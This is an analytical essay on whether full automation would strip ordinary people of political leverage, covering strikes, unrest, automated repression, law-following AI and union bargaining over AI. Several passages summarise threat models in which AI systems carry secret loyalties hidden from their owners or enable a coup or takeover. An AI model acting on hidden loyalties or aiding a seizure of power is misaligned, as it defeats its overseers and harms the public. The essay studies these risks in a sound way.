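In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi doubts that proposed norms against giving AI systems too much autonomy can hold unless people have leverage to punish those who break them. An owner who kept paying high taxes out of decency would have less to invest than a rival who stopped. If nobody punished the rival, he would gradually come to own more of the economy, and the average owner would become less generous even if no individual changed his mind.

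### A strike as an appeal

A strike that does a ruler no harm may still change his mind or someone else's. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), Gene Sharp described three ways nonviolent action can succeed. Opponents may be converted, coming to agree with the protesters. They may accommodate, granting the demand without agreeing because it seems the best way out. Or they may be coerced, when they still want to refuse but no longer can. Under full automation, strikers could not coerce a ruler by stopping work, but they could still convert him, and he might accommodate them if he cared what others thought of him.

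Prisoners on hunger strike can already put pressure on a government that does not need their work. The British government force-fed suffragettes from 1909 because it did not want them to die in its prisons. Beetham's theory explains how a work stoppage might also have some effect even if it does no economic harm. He counts noncooperation as a withdrawal of consent, and thinks it damages a ruler's legitimacy more when more people take part.

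Strikers would still have to show that they were serious, however, and leaving an unnecessary job would not show much. They could make a real sacrifice by refusing their public payments, perhaps for a few days at a time. This would save the government money, so it would not put pressure on it, but it might work better than a strike as an appeal because nobody could mistake it for an attempt to get more by making trouble.

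Disabled Americans won an important political victory in 1977, largely through moral appeal. A 1973 law banned discrimination against them in any program that received federal money, but it had little effect without detailed regulations, which successive administrations delayed. On 5 April 1977 protesters occupied federal offices in several cities. In San Francisco more than a hundred stayed for over three weeks, some without the equipment or personal care they normally relied on. Many had no job to walk out of, because employers would not hire them. The Black Panther Party brought hot meals, and members of Congress held a hearing in the building. On 28 April the health secretary, Joseph Califano, signed the regulations.

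The occupation inconvenienced one government office, which was hardly enough to force a change in national policy. The protesters' main advantage was that Congress had already accepted their principle, so they could ask the government to follow its own law. They also had influential sympathizers, and President Carter's party had reason to care that they and their families could vote. The case shows that people can win without economic leverage, but because these protesters had the vote, it doesn't show that people can win without that as well.

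Sharp thought that conversion is harder when the two sides share few beliefs, or when the social distance between them is so great that one side hardly regards the other as fellow human beings. Leicht expects that distance to grow between owners and everyone else. If so, appeals would work best in the early years of full automation and become less effective as the public came to need them more. They would also work better for some demands than for others. A ruler who was ashamed of cutting a benefit might restore it, but he is unlikely to resign out of shame.

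### Signs that the habit was decaying

Total social spending would be a poor measure of decay, because full automation would greatly increase the number of people who needed support. Suppose a country spends 20 percent of GDP on a quarter of its people. Each receives 80 percent of average income. If 95 percent of people later depend on public payments and spending doubles to 40 percent of GDP, each receives only 42 percent of average income. Judged by total spending, the country would seem more generous, even though each recipient's share had fallen by almost half.

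Lindert's "support ratio", which compares spending per older person with average income, avoids this mistake. But the ratio can fall without signaling decay. It has been falling slowly in Germany since 1987 and in Sweden since 1992 as both countries try to afford pensions for an aging population, yet the real value of what each older person receives has not been cut. If the economy in the example also grew tenfold, people would be about five times richer even with the smaller share. It would be more worrying if a government cut payments in real terms while its economy was growing and the number of claimants was steady.

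The timing of any cuts would help show which view is right. Deep cuts within a few years of full automation would support the thin veneer view. If payments were still secure after two or three generations, under owners who had never known a society in which people worked, the utopians would have a good case. Stable payments in the first decade would tell us little, because both the utopians and Leicht expect them. Leicht also predicts that attempts to repair the damage will fail, for instance that a majority will vote to restore a benefit and not get it. He recognizes that this evidence might come too late to be useful.

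Changes in belief might show up earlier. Gerschewski suggests comparing what rulers claim in public with what people experience. He also suggests counting protests, but warns that people may stay at home out of fear rather than contentment. Surveys could track support for sharing. In one OECD survey, an average of 72 percent of people wanted their government to do more for their economic and social security, and 5 percent wanted it to do less. Under full automation, though, most respondents would be living on public payments and would want them to continue. The opinions that mattered would be those of the owners and officials who paid, and an ordinary national survey would reach hardly any of them.

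## The threat of unrest and who controls armed force

The fourth reply to the obsolescence thesis is that rulers have made concessions because they feared riots and revolution as well as strikes, so even a government that feels no duty toward its people may fear them. People without jobs can still fill the capital, and full automation would give them more time to gather. In the earlier example of the ruler and the strike, unrest would leave *d* at zero but could still raise *p*, the ruler's added risk of losing office.

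Spare time doesn't always make people protest. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had little to do, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many dropped out of political life. But they were also very poor. People living comfortably on public payments in a country where nobody had a job might behave differently.

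In the summer of 1932, thousands of unemployed veterans camped in Washington to demand early payment of a bonus that the law had promised them for 1945. The Senate rejected the demand, and in July the army drove them out of the city. Congress finally paid the bonus in 1936, over President Roosevelt's veto. The veterans probably owed this more to their votes and their supporters in Congress than to anyone's fear of revolt, since the army had obeyed an order to disperse former soldiers.

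### Why repression has needed people

Soldiers sometimes disobey, and may stand aside while others overthrow the government. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government therefore cannot badly mistreat the part of the population its soldiers and police come from.

One officer's refusal is seldom enough to stop a crackdown. In May 1989 the Chinese government ordered troops into Beijing to end the protests in Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men in. The government replaced him, and a military court later sentenced him to five years in prison. His army took part in the killings of 3 and 4 June under another commander, alongside units from distant provinces.

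A ruler who needs many soldiers cannot rely only on the most obedient. Suppose one in ten members of a 2,000-strong force would obey any order. If clearing the capital takes 1,000 soldiers, the ruler can count on only 200 and must find the other 800 among people who might refuse. If it takes 20, he can choose them all from the 200.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure how much refusals matter in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Nonviolent campaigns that brought about defections in the security forces were 46 times more likely to succeed than those that did not.

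The last figure is probably a ratio of odds. If campaigns without defections succeeded 20 percent of the time, their odds would be 1 to 4, and odds 46 times better would mean success 92 percent of the time. If the share of campaigns with defections fell from half to zero, the average chance of success would fall from 56 percent to 20 percent. In the earlier example of the coast and the interior, the ruler canceled elections whenever the public's chance of removing him fell below 30 percent, so the loss of defections could be enough to make him cancel them.

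These percentages are only an illustration, and the real effect of defections is probably smaller than the figure of 46 suggests. Soldiers often change sides because they see that a government is about to fall, in which case the campaign's success explains the defection as much as the defection explains the success. The data also leave out movements that police broke up before they were large enough to count as campaigns.

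Chenoweth's later findings are less favorable to the reply. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) reports that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded. One explanation it offers is that recent movements have relied too much on street demonstrations and neglected general strikes and other forms of noncooperation. People without jobs could still demonstrate, but they could not hold a general strike.

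Technology changed how many soldiers governments needed long before AI. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied the armies of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that railroads mattered more to the size of armies than the French Revolution did, because railroads allowed a government to move and feed enormous numbers of men. Many historians credit the Revolution with creating the mass army, but they found little sign that it was a turning point in the size of armies. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made large armies less useful. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945, nearly 9 percent of its population, and has about 1.3 million on active duty now.

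Most rich democracies abolished conscription or let it lapse after the 1960s, and their citizens kept the vote. This gives some reason to doubt that ordinary people's rights depend on their usefulness as soldiers. But these countries still needed their citizens to work and pay taxes, and their smaller armies were still made up of people who could refuse to fire on a crowd.

### What automated forces would change

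Borretti observes that machines able to fight wars can also fight civil wars. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the restraints that human soldiers and police place on a government, because machines do not come from any part of the population and, if the government controls them successfully, do not act on their own convictions. They add that such systems would not form rival centers of power the way generals and police chiefs sometimes do. A ruler might therefore want automated forces even if the public were quiet. Governments would also want them because other governments had them.

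Repression is not this automated in 2026. Congress authorized about 1.3 million active-duty troops for the fiscal year, and American state and local police employed nearly 800,000 sworn officers in 2018, the year covered by the latest published full federal census. A Defense Department directive issued in January 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but does not ban them. Surveillance is much more automated. In many cities, software can find a face in a crowd, though a person usually makes the arrest. As early as 2019, Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* found governments using AI for surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries it examined.

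Even a partial change would matter. A police force that used software to watch everyone and officers to make arrests might need far fewer officers, and could be more careful about whom it hired. But each remaining person would be harder to do without, as with the data-center technicians. If twenty people ran all of a country's armed machines, three or four of them might be able to disable the machines by refusing to work.

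Drago and Laine object to relying on the fear of revolt for three reasons. First, a ruler who shares money only because he is frightened still gains nothing from educating people or keeping them healthy, so the intelligence curse remains. Second, he can return to repression later. Third, Drago and Laine expect surveillance and drones to make revolt no longer a credible threat.

The first objection matters more to the theory than to the people receiving the money, since a family can live on a pension whatever the government's motive for paying it. The second would apply to every concession that rests on leverage, including those won by strikes, and some Gulf rulers who increased welfare spending under threat have kept it up for decades. Rulers usually go back on such concessions when the danger has passed, so the second objection depends largely on the third, which in turn depends on how well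 automated forces would work.

A force that could put down any uprising could also remove other members of the elite. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that people who seize or keep power illegally have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI could free them from this need in three ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone who helped build the systems could give them loyalties hidden from their official owners. Or a small group could have sole access to abilities that make a coup easier, such as superior planning or cyberattack. They add that plotters need not match a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the other forces stayed out.

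These dangers give legislators, judges, generals and rival companies a selfish reason to limit who can command the machines. A senator who cared nothing for the unemployed would still not want the president to have an army that could never disobey him. Davidson and his co-authors recommend inspecting AI systems for secret loyalties and adopting rules that stop them from helping with a coup, whoever gives the order. Ordinary people would benefit if these measures prevented a dictatorship. But a law requiring a dozen senior officials to approve every use of the machines would protect the officials from one another and do little for the public if all twelve agreed to clear protesters from the streets.

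### When the ability to cause trouble invites repression

The reply assumes that a frightened ruler makes concessions, but he may instead try to remove the cause of his fear. Duvenaud expects governments to do this once many people are free to protest all day. In his August 2025 interview for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, he argues that people living on public payments might feel forced to become something like full-time activists. He expects that governments that did not restrict their citizens' power would be swayed by whichever group was winning that week, and would fall behind governments that did.

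Suppose a ruler can keep the peace by conceding 30 a year. He could instead buy an automated police force for 200, which would cost another 5 a year to run. Either option would cost 240 over eight years, and the police would be cheaper after that. If people became better at protesting and could extract 60 a year, the police would be the cheaper option in less than four years.

| Yearly concessions | Price of the police | Yearly running cost | Years until the police are cheaper |
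|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 5 | 8 |
| 60 | 200 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 50 | 5 | 2 |

When the public can win larger concessions, its ruler therefore has more reason to remove its ability to win any. Falling machine prices strengthen this motive. The example leaves out the risk that people might anticipate the new police and protest while they still could, before the police were ready.

Some evidence from China fits Duvenaud's prediction. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local authorities bought more of the technology after unrest, and places that bought more had less unrest afterward. Less unrest may mean that people are frightened or that officials have settled their complaints. The government studied also had little tolerance for protest already, and one that had to win elections might have bought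 less facial recognition and spent more on local services.

Duvenaud's argument also depends on how a government distributes money. People have most reason to campaign as groups when officials decide what each group receives. If a law gave everyone an equal and fixed share of national output, students or pensioners could gain little by campaigning against each other, although they could all still campaign for a larger share. The government would then face fewer daily quarrels and have less reason to restrict the people involved, though it could still restrict them for other reasons.

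People would presumably have their own AI systems to advise them and help them organize, but Duvenaud doubts that these would be enough. Nearly everybody supports banning AI from helping people build bombs, but a government that does so must also decide whether AI may help them organize a very effective protest. He suspects that officials would keep the full versions for themselves and leave the public with weaker ones. He thinks the most likely outcome combines his own theory with that of *AI-Enabled Coups*. In this scenario, people would slowly lose their connection to the state until much of the military was automated, and then a coup or some unfamiliar kind of takeover would quickly finish the process.

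### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

If soldiers have sometimes protected the public by refusing orders, engineers could try to build machines that do the same. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents (systems that can do a person's computer work) should refuse to break the law for the people they serve. They think this matters most in government. They call an agent without this restriction an "AI henchman", which would obey the law only when breaking it might get its master into trouble.

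Human officials have more reasons to hesitate. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's 2024 dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the courts could not punish the president, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. The threat of prison would not deter an AI system given the same order, and nobody could meaningfully punish it.

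O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss people with far less power than a president's rival, such as a prisoner whose warden wants to punish him for disrespect. The warden might forge a doctor's note ordering the pharmacy to withhold medicine that keeps the prisoner from going blind. American prisoners cannot vote in most states, and the government hardly needs their work, so they already resemble a public that has no leverage. The law still protects them, though imperfectly, and software that refused to carry out the warden's order would protect the prisoner before he went blind rather than after.

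In March 1920, a law-following system in the German Chancellery would have done what Arnold Brecht did, recognizing Bauer as chancellor and refusing to work for Kapp. Such systems could therefore help enforce election results, which counting votes alone does not do. If every armed machine in a country refused to serve a president who had canceled an election, voters would not need the strength to overthrow him themselves.

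The machines would do much less to preserve the threat of unrest. Protests that frighten rulers often break the law, for instance by blocking roads or occupying buildings. Police officers sometimes let this pass because they sympathize or would rather go home. A machine that refused to shoot peaceful demonstrators might still clear every illegal demonstration on the first day. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter et al., 2026) reports a related worry among the scholars who met in Cambridge in August 2025. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and automation could enforce some rules more strictly than legislators intended.

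Legislators also didn't write today's laws for machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that an act that is harmless when one person does it can be harmful when AI does it with superhuman speed or on a huge scale. The law usually allows a police officer to watch someone in a public street. Machines that watched everyone in every street all day might break no law either, but few people would then dare to plan a protest.

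*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also objects on technical grounds that calling AI systems software makes them sound more predictable than they are, because they learn their behavior in training and no fixed set of rules describes it. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the systems read the law as written, which current models can do with some reliability, instead of translating statutes into code. They would also test the systems before the government could use them. A system that passed every test might still fail in a crisis unlike any of them. Soldiers are unpredictable too, but they do not all share the same flaw, whereas thousands of copies of one model might make the same mistake at once.

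### Who would decide what is unlawful

The answer would be easy in Kapp's case and hard in many others. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the question open but work through several possibilities. An AI system could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might then act on a conclusion no judge had ever reached, which would be alarming in a system that controlled weapons. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but it would have to disregard possibilities such as bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon, since these do not make a crime lawful. Many legal limits on the executive are also unlikely ever to come before a court.

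American presidents can already fill that gap by issuing interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, a power they usually leave to Justice Department lawyers. If military AI had to accept these interpretations, a president who wanted to do something illegal would first ask his lawyers to call it legal. If it could reject them, engineers and judges would have taken over part of the president's authority. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law that allowed this would intrude too far on the president's powers.

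Courts would be more independent, but one court could become too powerful. A ruling by a single district judge might change the behavior of every government system in the country overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from across the country. Any one judge's eccentric views would then matter less, and a ruler would have to pressure more judges. But a panel would take time, and during the Kapp Putsch, officials in Berlin had to decide within hours whom to obey while the legal government was on its way to Dresden.

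The government would first have to accept these limits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that Congress could require official AI agents to run only on chips that refuse uncertified systems. This would give considerable power to whoever issued the certificates and to anyone able to replace the chips. O'Keefe and colleagues think the strongest objection to their proposal is that it might slow the government's adoption of AI. Competition could make governments impatient with tests, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that society has not rejected autonomous agents that lack credible means of making them safe, despite an old prediction that it would.

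Even an honest court and a reliable machine would enforce only existing law, while soldiers and officials sometimes refuse legal orders. China's 1982 constitution allowed the cabinet to declare martial law in parts of Beijing, so in 1989 a law-following system in General Xu's place might have led the troops in. Such a system would have turned Kapp's men away in 1920, but it would also have served Hitler in January 1933, because the president had lawfully appointed him.

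## Using the leverage of work before it is gone

The fifth reply to the obsolescence thesis is that workers could use their leverage now to win protections that would outlast it. Strikes may achieve nothing under full automation, but no country has reached it, and workers can still stop trains, hospitals and ports. Their choice of demands would matter, because a pay rise ends when the job does, while a share in the profits of AI might support people for the rest of their lives, provided nobody took it away.

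Concessions won by a strike are hard to guarantee because of the commitment problem: people do not believe a promise if whoever makes it will later have no reason to keep it. Suppose a government facing a general strike promised every citizen an income from 2040 onward. If machines were doing all the work by then, a second strike would not harm the government, so it could safely break the promise. Strikers who foresaw this would want a stronger guarantee.

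### Why elites might give up power instead of money

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Acemoglu and Robinson used this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. Each year, everyone first learns whether conditions favor a revolution. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and decides how much to pay the poor. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds and takes everything from the elite, but it also destroys part of the economy. In most years it would destroy so much that nobody would attempt it.

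In a quiet year the elite has nothing to fear and pays nothing. The poor know this, so in a dangerous year they judge an offer both by its size and by how often the elite will have to repeat it.

Suppose a revolution would be worth 60 to the poor over the next twenty years, after allowing for the damage. The elite can pay them at most 10 in any one year, because a higher tax would drive people into untaxed work at home and raise nothing. If the poor can threaten revolution in only three of the twenty years, they can expect at most 30 in payments, which is less than the revolution is worth, so they revolt. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote. The new majority then sets the tax and collects 10 every year, or 200 in all. The elite would much rather pay 30, but the poor won't settle for that, and a revolution would leave the elite with nothing.

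If the poor could threaten revolution in eight of the twenty years, payments could reach 80 and the elite could keep the vote to itself. A stronger labor movement might therefore win money without gaining power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this happened in Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe. Germany's rulers created a welfare state but kept a parliament that could not appoint ministers, while Britain and France extended the vote. The model doesn't prove that fear of revolution drove these reforms, although Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that several neighboring countries introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848.

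Acemoglu and Robinson shared the Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson in 2024. In its background paper for the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) used the commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions often persist after rulers set them up.

In the model, the threat of revolution fades but may return, so the elite has some reason to keep paying. Full automation would make the problem worse, because workers replaced by machines would never regain their leverage. Promises of future money would therefore be worth very little, and workers would have every reason to demand power instead.

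But most adults in rich democracies already have the vote, the main concession in the model, so they would need something else, such as a constitutional right to an income, public ownership of AI companies, or limits on who can command automated police. South Korea and Taiwan gave away land in the late 1940s and early 1950s, partly because their rulers feared communism. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the South Korean reform redistributed half of all farmland. A family that owns a field does not need the government to pay it every year. Machines would be harder to share out this way, because a family cannot run a small piece of a data center by itself as it can farm a field.

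### Choosing between money and protection

Suppose workers expect to have leverage for only the first three of the next twenty years. They can use it to obtain 10 a year, which elites will stop paying once the leverage is gone, or they can accept 6 a year with legal protection. The first choice yields 30 in total. The second yields 18 in the first three years and, if the protection holds, another 102 in the remaining seventeen. If *h* is the chance that it holds, the second choice is worth 18 + 102*h* on average, which is more than 30 if *h* exceeds about 12 percent.

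Protection can therefore be worth choosing even if it will probably fail. How likely it has to be to hold depends on how long workers expect their leverage to last:

| Years of leverage out of 20 | Total at 10 a year, revocable | Total at 6 a year if protection fails | Total at 6 a year if it holds | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 120 | 4% |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | 120 | 12% |
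| 6 | 60 | 36 | 120 | 29% |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 67% |
| 12 | 120 | 72 | 120 | 100% |

Someone who thinks full automation is twelve or more years away should take the money, at least over this period. So a programmer who expects to lose her job soon and a plumber who doesn't could disagree about what their unions should demand, even if they trusted the government equally.

Protection need not last forever either. In the three-year case, it makes up the difference if it lasts two years after the leverage is gone, because two payments of 6 bring the total to 30. Leicht expects institutions to keep working for some time from habit alone, so on his view two years should be easy to reach. That would still be little comfort to people who then had nothing for fifteen years.

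In *From Industrial Sedition to Industrial Democracy to the End of Unionism*, White thinks American unions chose badly when they faced a similar choice between money and control. Earlier craft workers had fought to decide how they did their jobs and which machines they used. Under the labor laws of the 1930s, unions gained recognition and better pay but mostly left those decisions to managers. White's clearest example is the "Treaty of Detroit", a 1950 agreement in which the United Auto Workers won much better pay and benefits from General Motors but gave up much of their say over working life.

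Union membership has since fallen from over 30 percent of American workers outside farming to less than 10 percent. About 4 million workers went on strike in 1970, but only 539,000 did in 2023, which newspapers called the year of the strike. White argues that unions had made themselves easier to defeat by giving up control. But he also describes foreign competition, automation and hostile employers, any of which might have weakened the unions even if they had bargained differently. It was also reasonable for the auto workers to take the money, since many of them kept their jobs and good pay for decades.

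### Whether protection would hold

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it has been extended. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this by saying that it is difficult to exclude people from politics after parties have formed. Much of that difficulty comes from what the excluded people can do, so full automation would weaken the assumption when workers most needed it to hold.

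The two economists dropped it in another paper from the same year, *A Theory of Political Transitions*. In this model, the rich can overthrow a democracy if they would save more in taxes than they would lose from the disruption of a coup. After its suffrage reform of 1912, Argentina lost its democracy to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. Coups are more likely in very unequal countries, where the majority votes for higher taxes, and in recessions, when a coup interrupts less business. The poor would like to prevent coups by promising low taxes, but they have a commitment problem too, because they could raise taxes once the danger had passed.

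The danger of a coup changes the timing example, because the chance that protection will hold depends on how much it costs elites. Suppose a coup would cost them 30. Protected payments of 6 a year would cost them 102 over the seventeen years after workers lost their leverage, so they would stage a coup. They would tolerate 1.7 a year, which would cost them about 29 over the same period. For the public, 1.7 a year for twenty years is worth 34, only slightly more than the 30 it could have had in cash. If automation halved the cost of a coup, because machines kept running during it, elites would tolerate at most about 0.9 a year, worth less than 18 to the public over twenty years.

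Acemoglu and Robinson suggest one way out of this. Land reform or better schooling can make people more equal before taxes, so that they vote for less redistribution and the rich have less to gain from a coup. This works best if the change is hard to reverse. It is also dangerous, because elites may act before the change is complete, as they cite happening in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Under full automation, schooling would no longer raise anyone's earnings, so people would need to own productive property instead, and trying to give it to them might itself provoke a coup.

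Elites may not need a coup to keep policy in their favor. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) argue in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* that people who lose formal power have a reason to invest in material power, which can partly or fully make up for the loss. They might lobby, bribe officials or pay armed groups. This may lead to what the paper calls a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy still favors the elite. More generous protection gives elites a reason to spend more on getting round it. They would fund this from the output of their machines, and the public would have no comparable resources.

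But these models treat the elite as a single player, and a divided elite might find it harder to organize a coup. A right that also protected some members of the elite, such as a constitutional ban on seizing anyone's shares, could last longer than a payment they all disliked.

Some of the protections that labor's supporters want would disappear along with the jobs. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the left-leaning British think tank IPPR, argues for rebuilding workers' power now. IPPR wants the law to make employers tell their staff how they use AI and consult them about it, and it wants workers to sit on company boards. These measures could slow job losses or spread the gains from AI more fairly, but a company with no employees would have no staff to consult or elect to its board. IPPR also proposes benefits, funded by a levy, that people could carry from one job to the next. Its plan is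 for workers whose jobs change, and people with no job at all would need rights that belonged to every citizen.

### How suddenly leverage might end

Workers who wanted to trade their leverage for protection would need some idea of how long that leverage would last. Labor's share of national income, which should fall as machines take over more of the work, might be a poor guide. If Borretti is right that strikes outside the service sector can still paralyze France, most office jobs could disappear without weakening a general strike.

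Suppose freight, ports, electricity, water and telecommunications all still depend on human workers, and a strike in any one of them would stop half of a ruler's income. If machines replaced people in offices and shops, labor's share of income might fall from 60 percent to 20 percent, but a strike could still stop half the ruler's income. That would remain true even after machines had taken over four of the five essential industries. When they took over the fifth, the strike would lose nearly all its force, perhaps within a year or two. Workers who had judged their leverage by the last successful strike would have had very little warning.

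This kind of leverage may require very few people. In November 2026, employers at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach reached a tentative agreement with about 250 watchmen who guard the terminal gates and patrol the docks. According to The Vanguard USA's *Tentative Deal Averts LA-Long Beach Port Watchmen Strike* (2026), the watchmen make up only about 2 percent of their union's members at the two ports, which are the busiest in the country. A strike by the watchmen could still have disrupted cargo if other dockworkers had refused to cross their picket lines.

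The case also suggests that as fewer workers have real leverage, it becomes cheaper to give them whatever they want for themselves, and they may then have no reason to hold out for everyone else's rights. Before the settlement, the employers had offered to raise full-time watchmen's average earnings from over $170,000 a year to $198,000. Even if all 250 worked full-time, the raise would have cost at most about $7 million a year, which is very little for two ports of that size.

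No such drop had happened by late 2026. Borretti, who worries about it more than most, still describes every advanced economy as effectively at full employment. At the end of 2025, more than 160 million Americans had jobs, and less than 5 percent of the labor force was unemployed. Just under one in five American firms told the Census Bureau they had recently used AI, which does not necessarily mean they replaced anyone. More than 2 million Americans drove heavy trucks, and over 3 million worked as registered nurses. When New York nurses went on strike in January 2026, hospitals brought in other nurses to replace them.

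Averages can hide losses in particular jobs, though. Covalen, an Irish contractor that reviews online content for Meta, announced 420 job cuts in November 2025. A month earlier, Meta had said it was cutting some content-moderation roles in the United States because of advances in technology, including AI. Covalen's staff went on strike in January over redundancy pay and union recognition. According to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies* (2026), Covalen found other posts for 108 people, but strikers said it refused to offer the rest more than the legal minimum, which would leave those with less than two years' service with nothing. Covalen had already decided it did not need most of the work, so it could let the strike continue without losing much.

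### Labor disputes over AI

Other workers have had more success because they bargained before machines could do their jobs. About 11,500 film and television writers in Hollywood went on strike in May 2023, months after the release of ChatGPT, and stayed out for nearly five months. Dollars & Sense's *AI and the Future of Work* (2023) reports that their contract made studios disclose which material AI had produced and barred them from forcing writers to use AI. The union also kept the right to challenge the use of scripts to train AI systems. The left-wing magazine concludes that writers now control how AI is used in their work, but this overstates their gains, because the contract did not stop studios from developing the technology. The 160,000 actors who joined the strike in July settled in November, after 118 days, and won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital copy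 of them.

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts won stronger terms. About 45,000 of them walked out for three days in October 2024, in a strike that JPMorgan analysts thought could cost the economy as much as $4.5 billion a day. They went back with a 62 percent pay rise over six years and an agreement to keep negotiating about automation until January. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took their side. The final contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and lets employers install partly automated equipment only if they guarantee jobs to go with it.

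This contract keeps people in the terminals, so the dockworkers keep their ability to strike rather than trading it for a pension or a share in profits. When the contract expires in 2030, they should still have the leverage to demand another one. However, American ports may remain less efficient than they could be, and shippers and their customers will pay for that. The public might also lose patience if every essential industry adopted such an arrangement.

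In 2026, terms on AI became common in American labor contracts. The largest strike over them began on 12 January, when nurses at three private hospital systems in New York walked out. AP's *Nurses and New York hospital system reach a tentative deal* (2026) reports that about 10,500 of them returned in February, with raises of more than 12 percent over three years and protections on the use of AI. Another 4,200 rejected a similar proposal and then reached their own tentative deal, with their contract's first AI safeguards. The nurses had also struck over staffing, health benefits and violence at work, so it is hard to tell how much of their effort went into the terms on AI.

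Small groups won some of the more specific terms. TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* describes a contract for 60 employees of a streaming news service, who had walked out for a day. CBS must tell their union about new generative AI systems and negotiate over the effects, and anyone it lays off because of AI gets one and a half times the usual severance pay. The Writers Guild's office staff went on strike against the Guild for 79 days. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* lists protection from replacement by AI among the gains the staff claimed.

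The Guild reached a tentative deal with the Hollywood studios in April without a strike. NPR's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) says the contract was expected to include new rules on AI, such as licensing for training. It would last four years, one more than usual, which could give writers an extra year of security. But American unions usually agree not to strike while a contract is in force, so if AI improved quickly, the writers might be unable to strike until 2030, when the studios might need them less.

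None of these was a political strike. The workers wanted better terms from their employers, who had no power to grant a constitutional right or a share of national income. Severance pay is closest to the revocable money in the timing example, and a ban on replacement lasts only as long as the union can renew it. These disputes show that workers can still win concessions over AI, but no group has yet tried to use its leverage to win protection for people who never work again.

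### What makes the exchange difficult

A government that no longer needs its citizens is a remote danger, so it is harder to organize against than a short-staffed ward, which nurses can see for themselves. Leicht expects the decline after full automation to be gradual, so he wants institutions to adapt before automation gets far ahead of them. He admits that nobody has a good proposal. A solution would have to be durable, reach beyond one country and keep most people able to contribute something of value. He also expects attempts to stop AI research altogether to fail, because they would make a country poorer and weaker than its rivals.

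Workers are also divided about what to protect. At Covalen, the people who found other posts mostly had longer service or spoke languages the company needed, so they had less reason to strike than their colleagues. At the Writers Guild, the union was in conflict with its own staff. Across the economy, some workers earn more because AI makes them more productive, while others lose their jobs to it. Unions would also need to act together, though their contracts expire at different times. The United Auto Workers tried to solve this in 2023 by setting its contracts with the Detroit carmakers to expire on 30 April 2028 and inviting other unions to choose the same date. If leverage is disappearing, unions that wait several years to strike together will have less of it when they do.

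Strikes may also encourage employers to automate. Dollars & Sense quotes Karl Marx as saying that one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 to arm capital against workers' revolts. In an earlier case, Manchester mill owners tired of strikes by skilled cotton spinners asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a machine that would spin without them. He patented his self-acting mule in 1825. It needed less skill but took decades to spread through the industry, and the men who tended it formed strong unions of their own.

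More recently, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, replaced the unionized workers on its helpline with a chatbot in 2023, then had to withdraw the chatbot because it gave dangerous advice. The timing led many people to suspect that the union was the reason for the replacement, though the charity may have had other reasons. Both cases suggest that a strike can make an employer want to replace workers even when the replacement can't do the job well. The risk to workers will grow as the technology improves.

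Suppose, in the timing example, that workers who stay quiet keep their leverage for three years and earn 30, while those who strike for protected payments of 6 a year lose it after two because employers hurry to replace them. The strikers get 12 for certain and another 108 if the protection holds. To match the 30 they would have earned by staying quiet, they need a 17 percent chance that it will hold, compared with 12 percent when striking did not speed up automation. If the strike cut their leverage to one year, they would need 21 percent. Faster automation therefore weakens the case for acting early, but early action is still better unless protection is very unlikely to last.

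### The people who build AI

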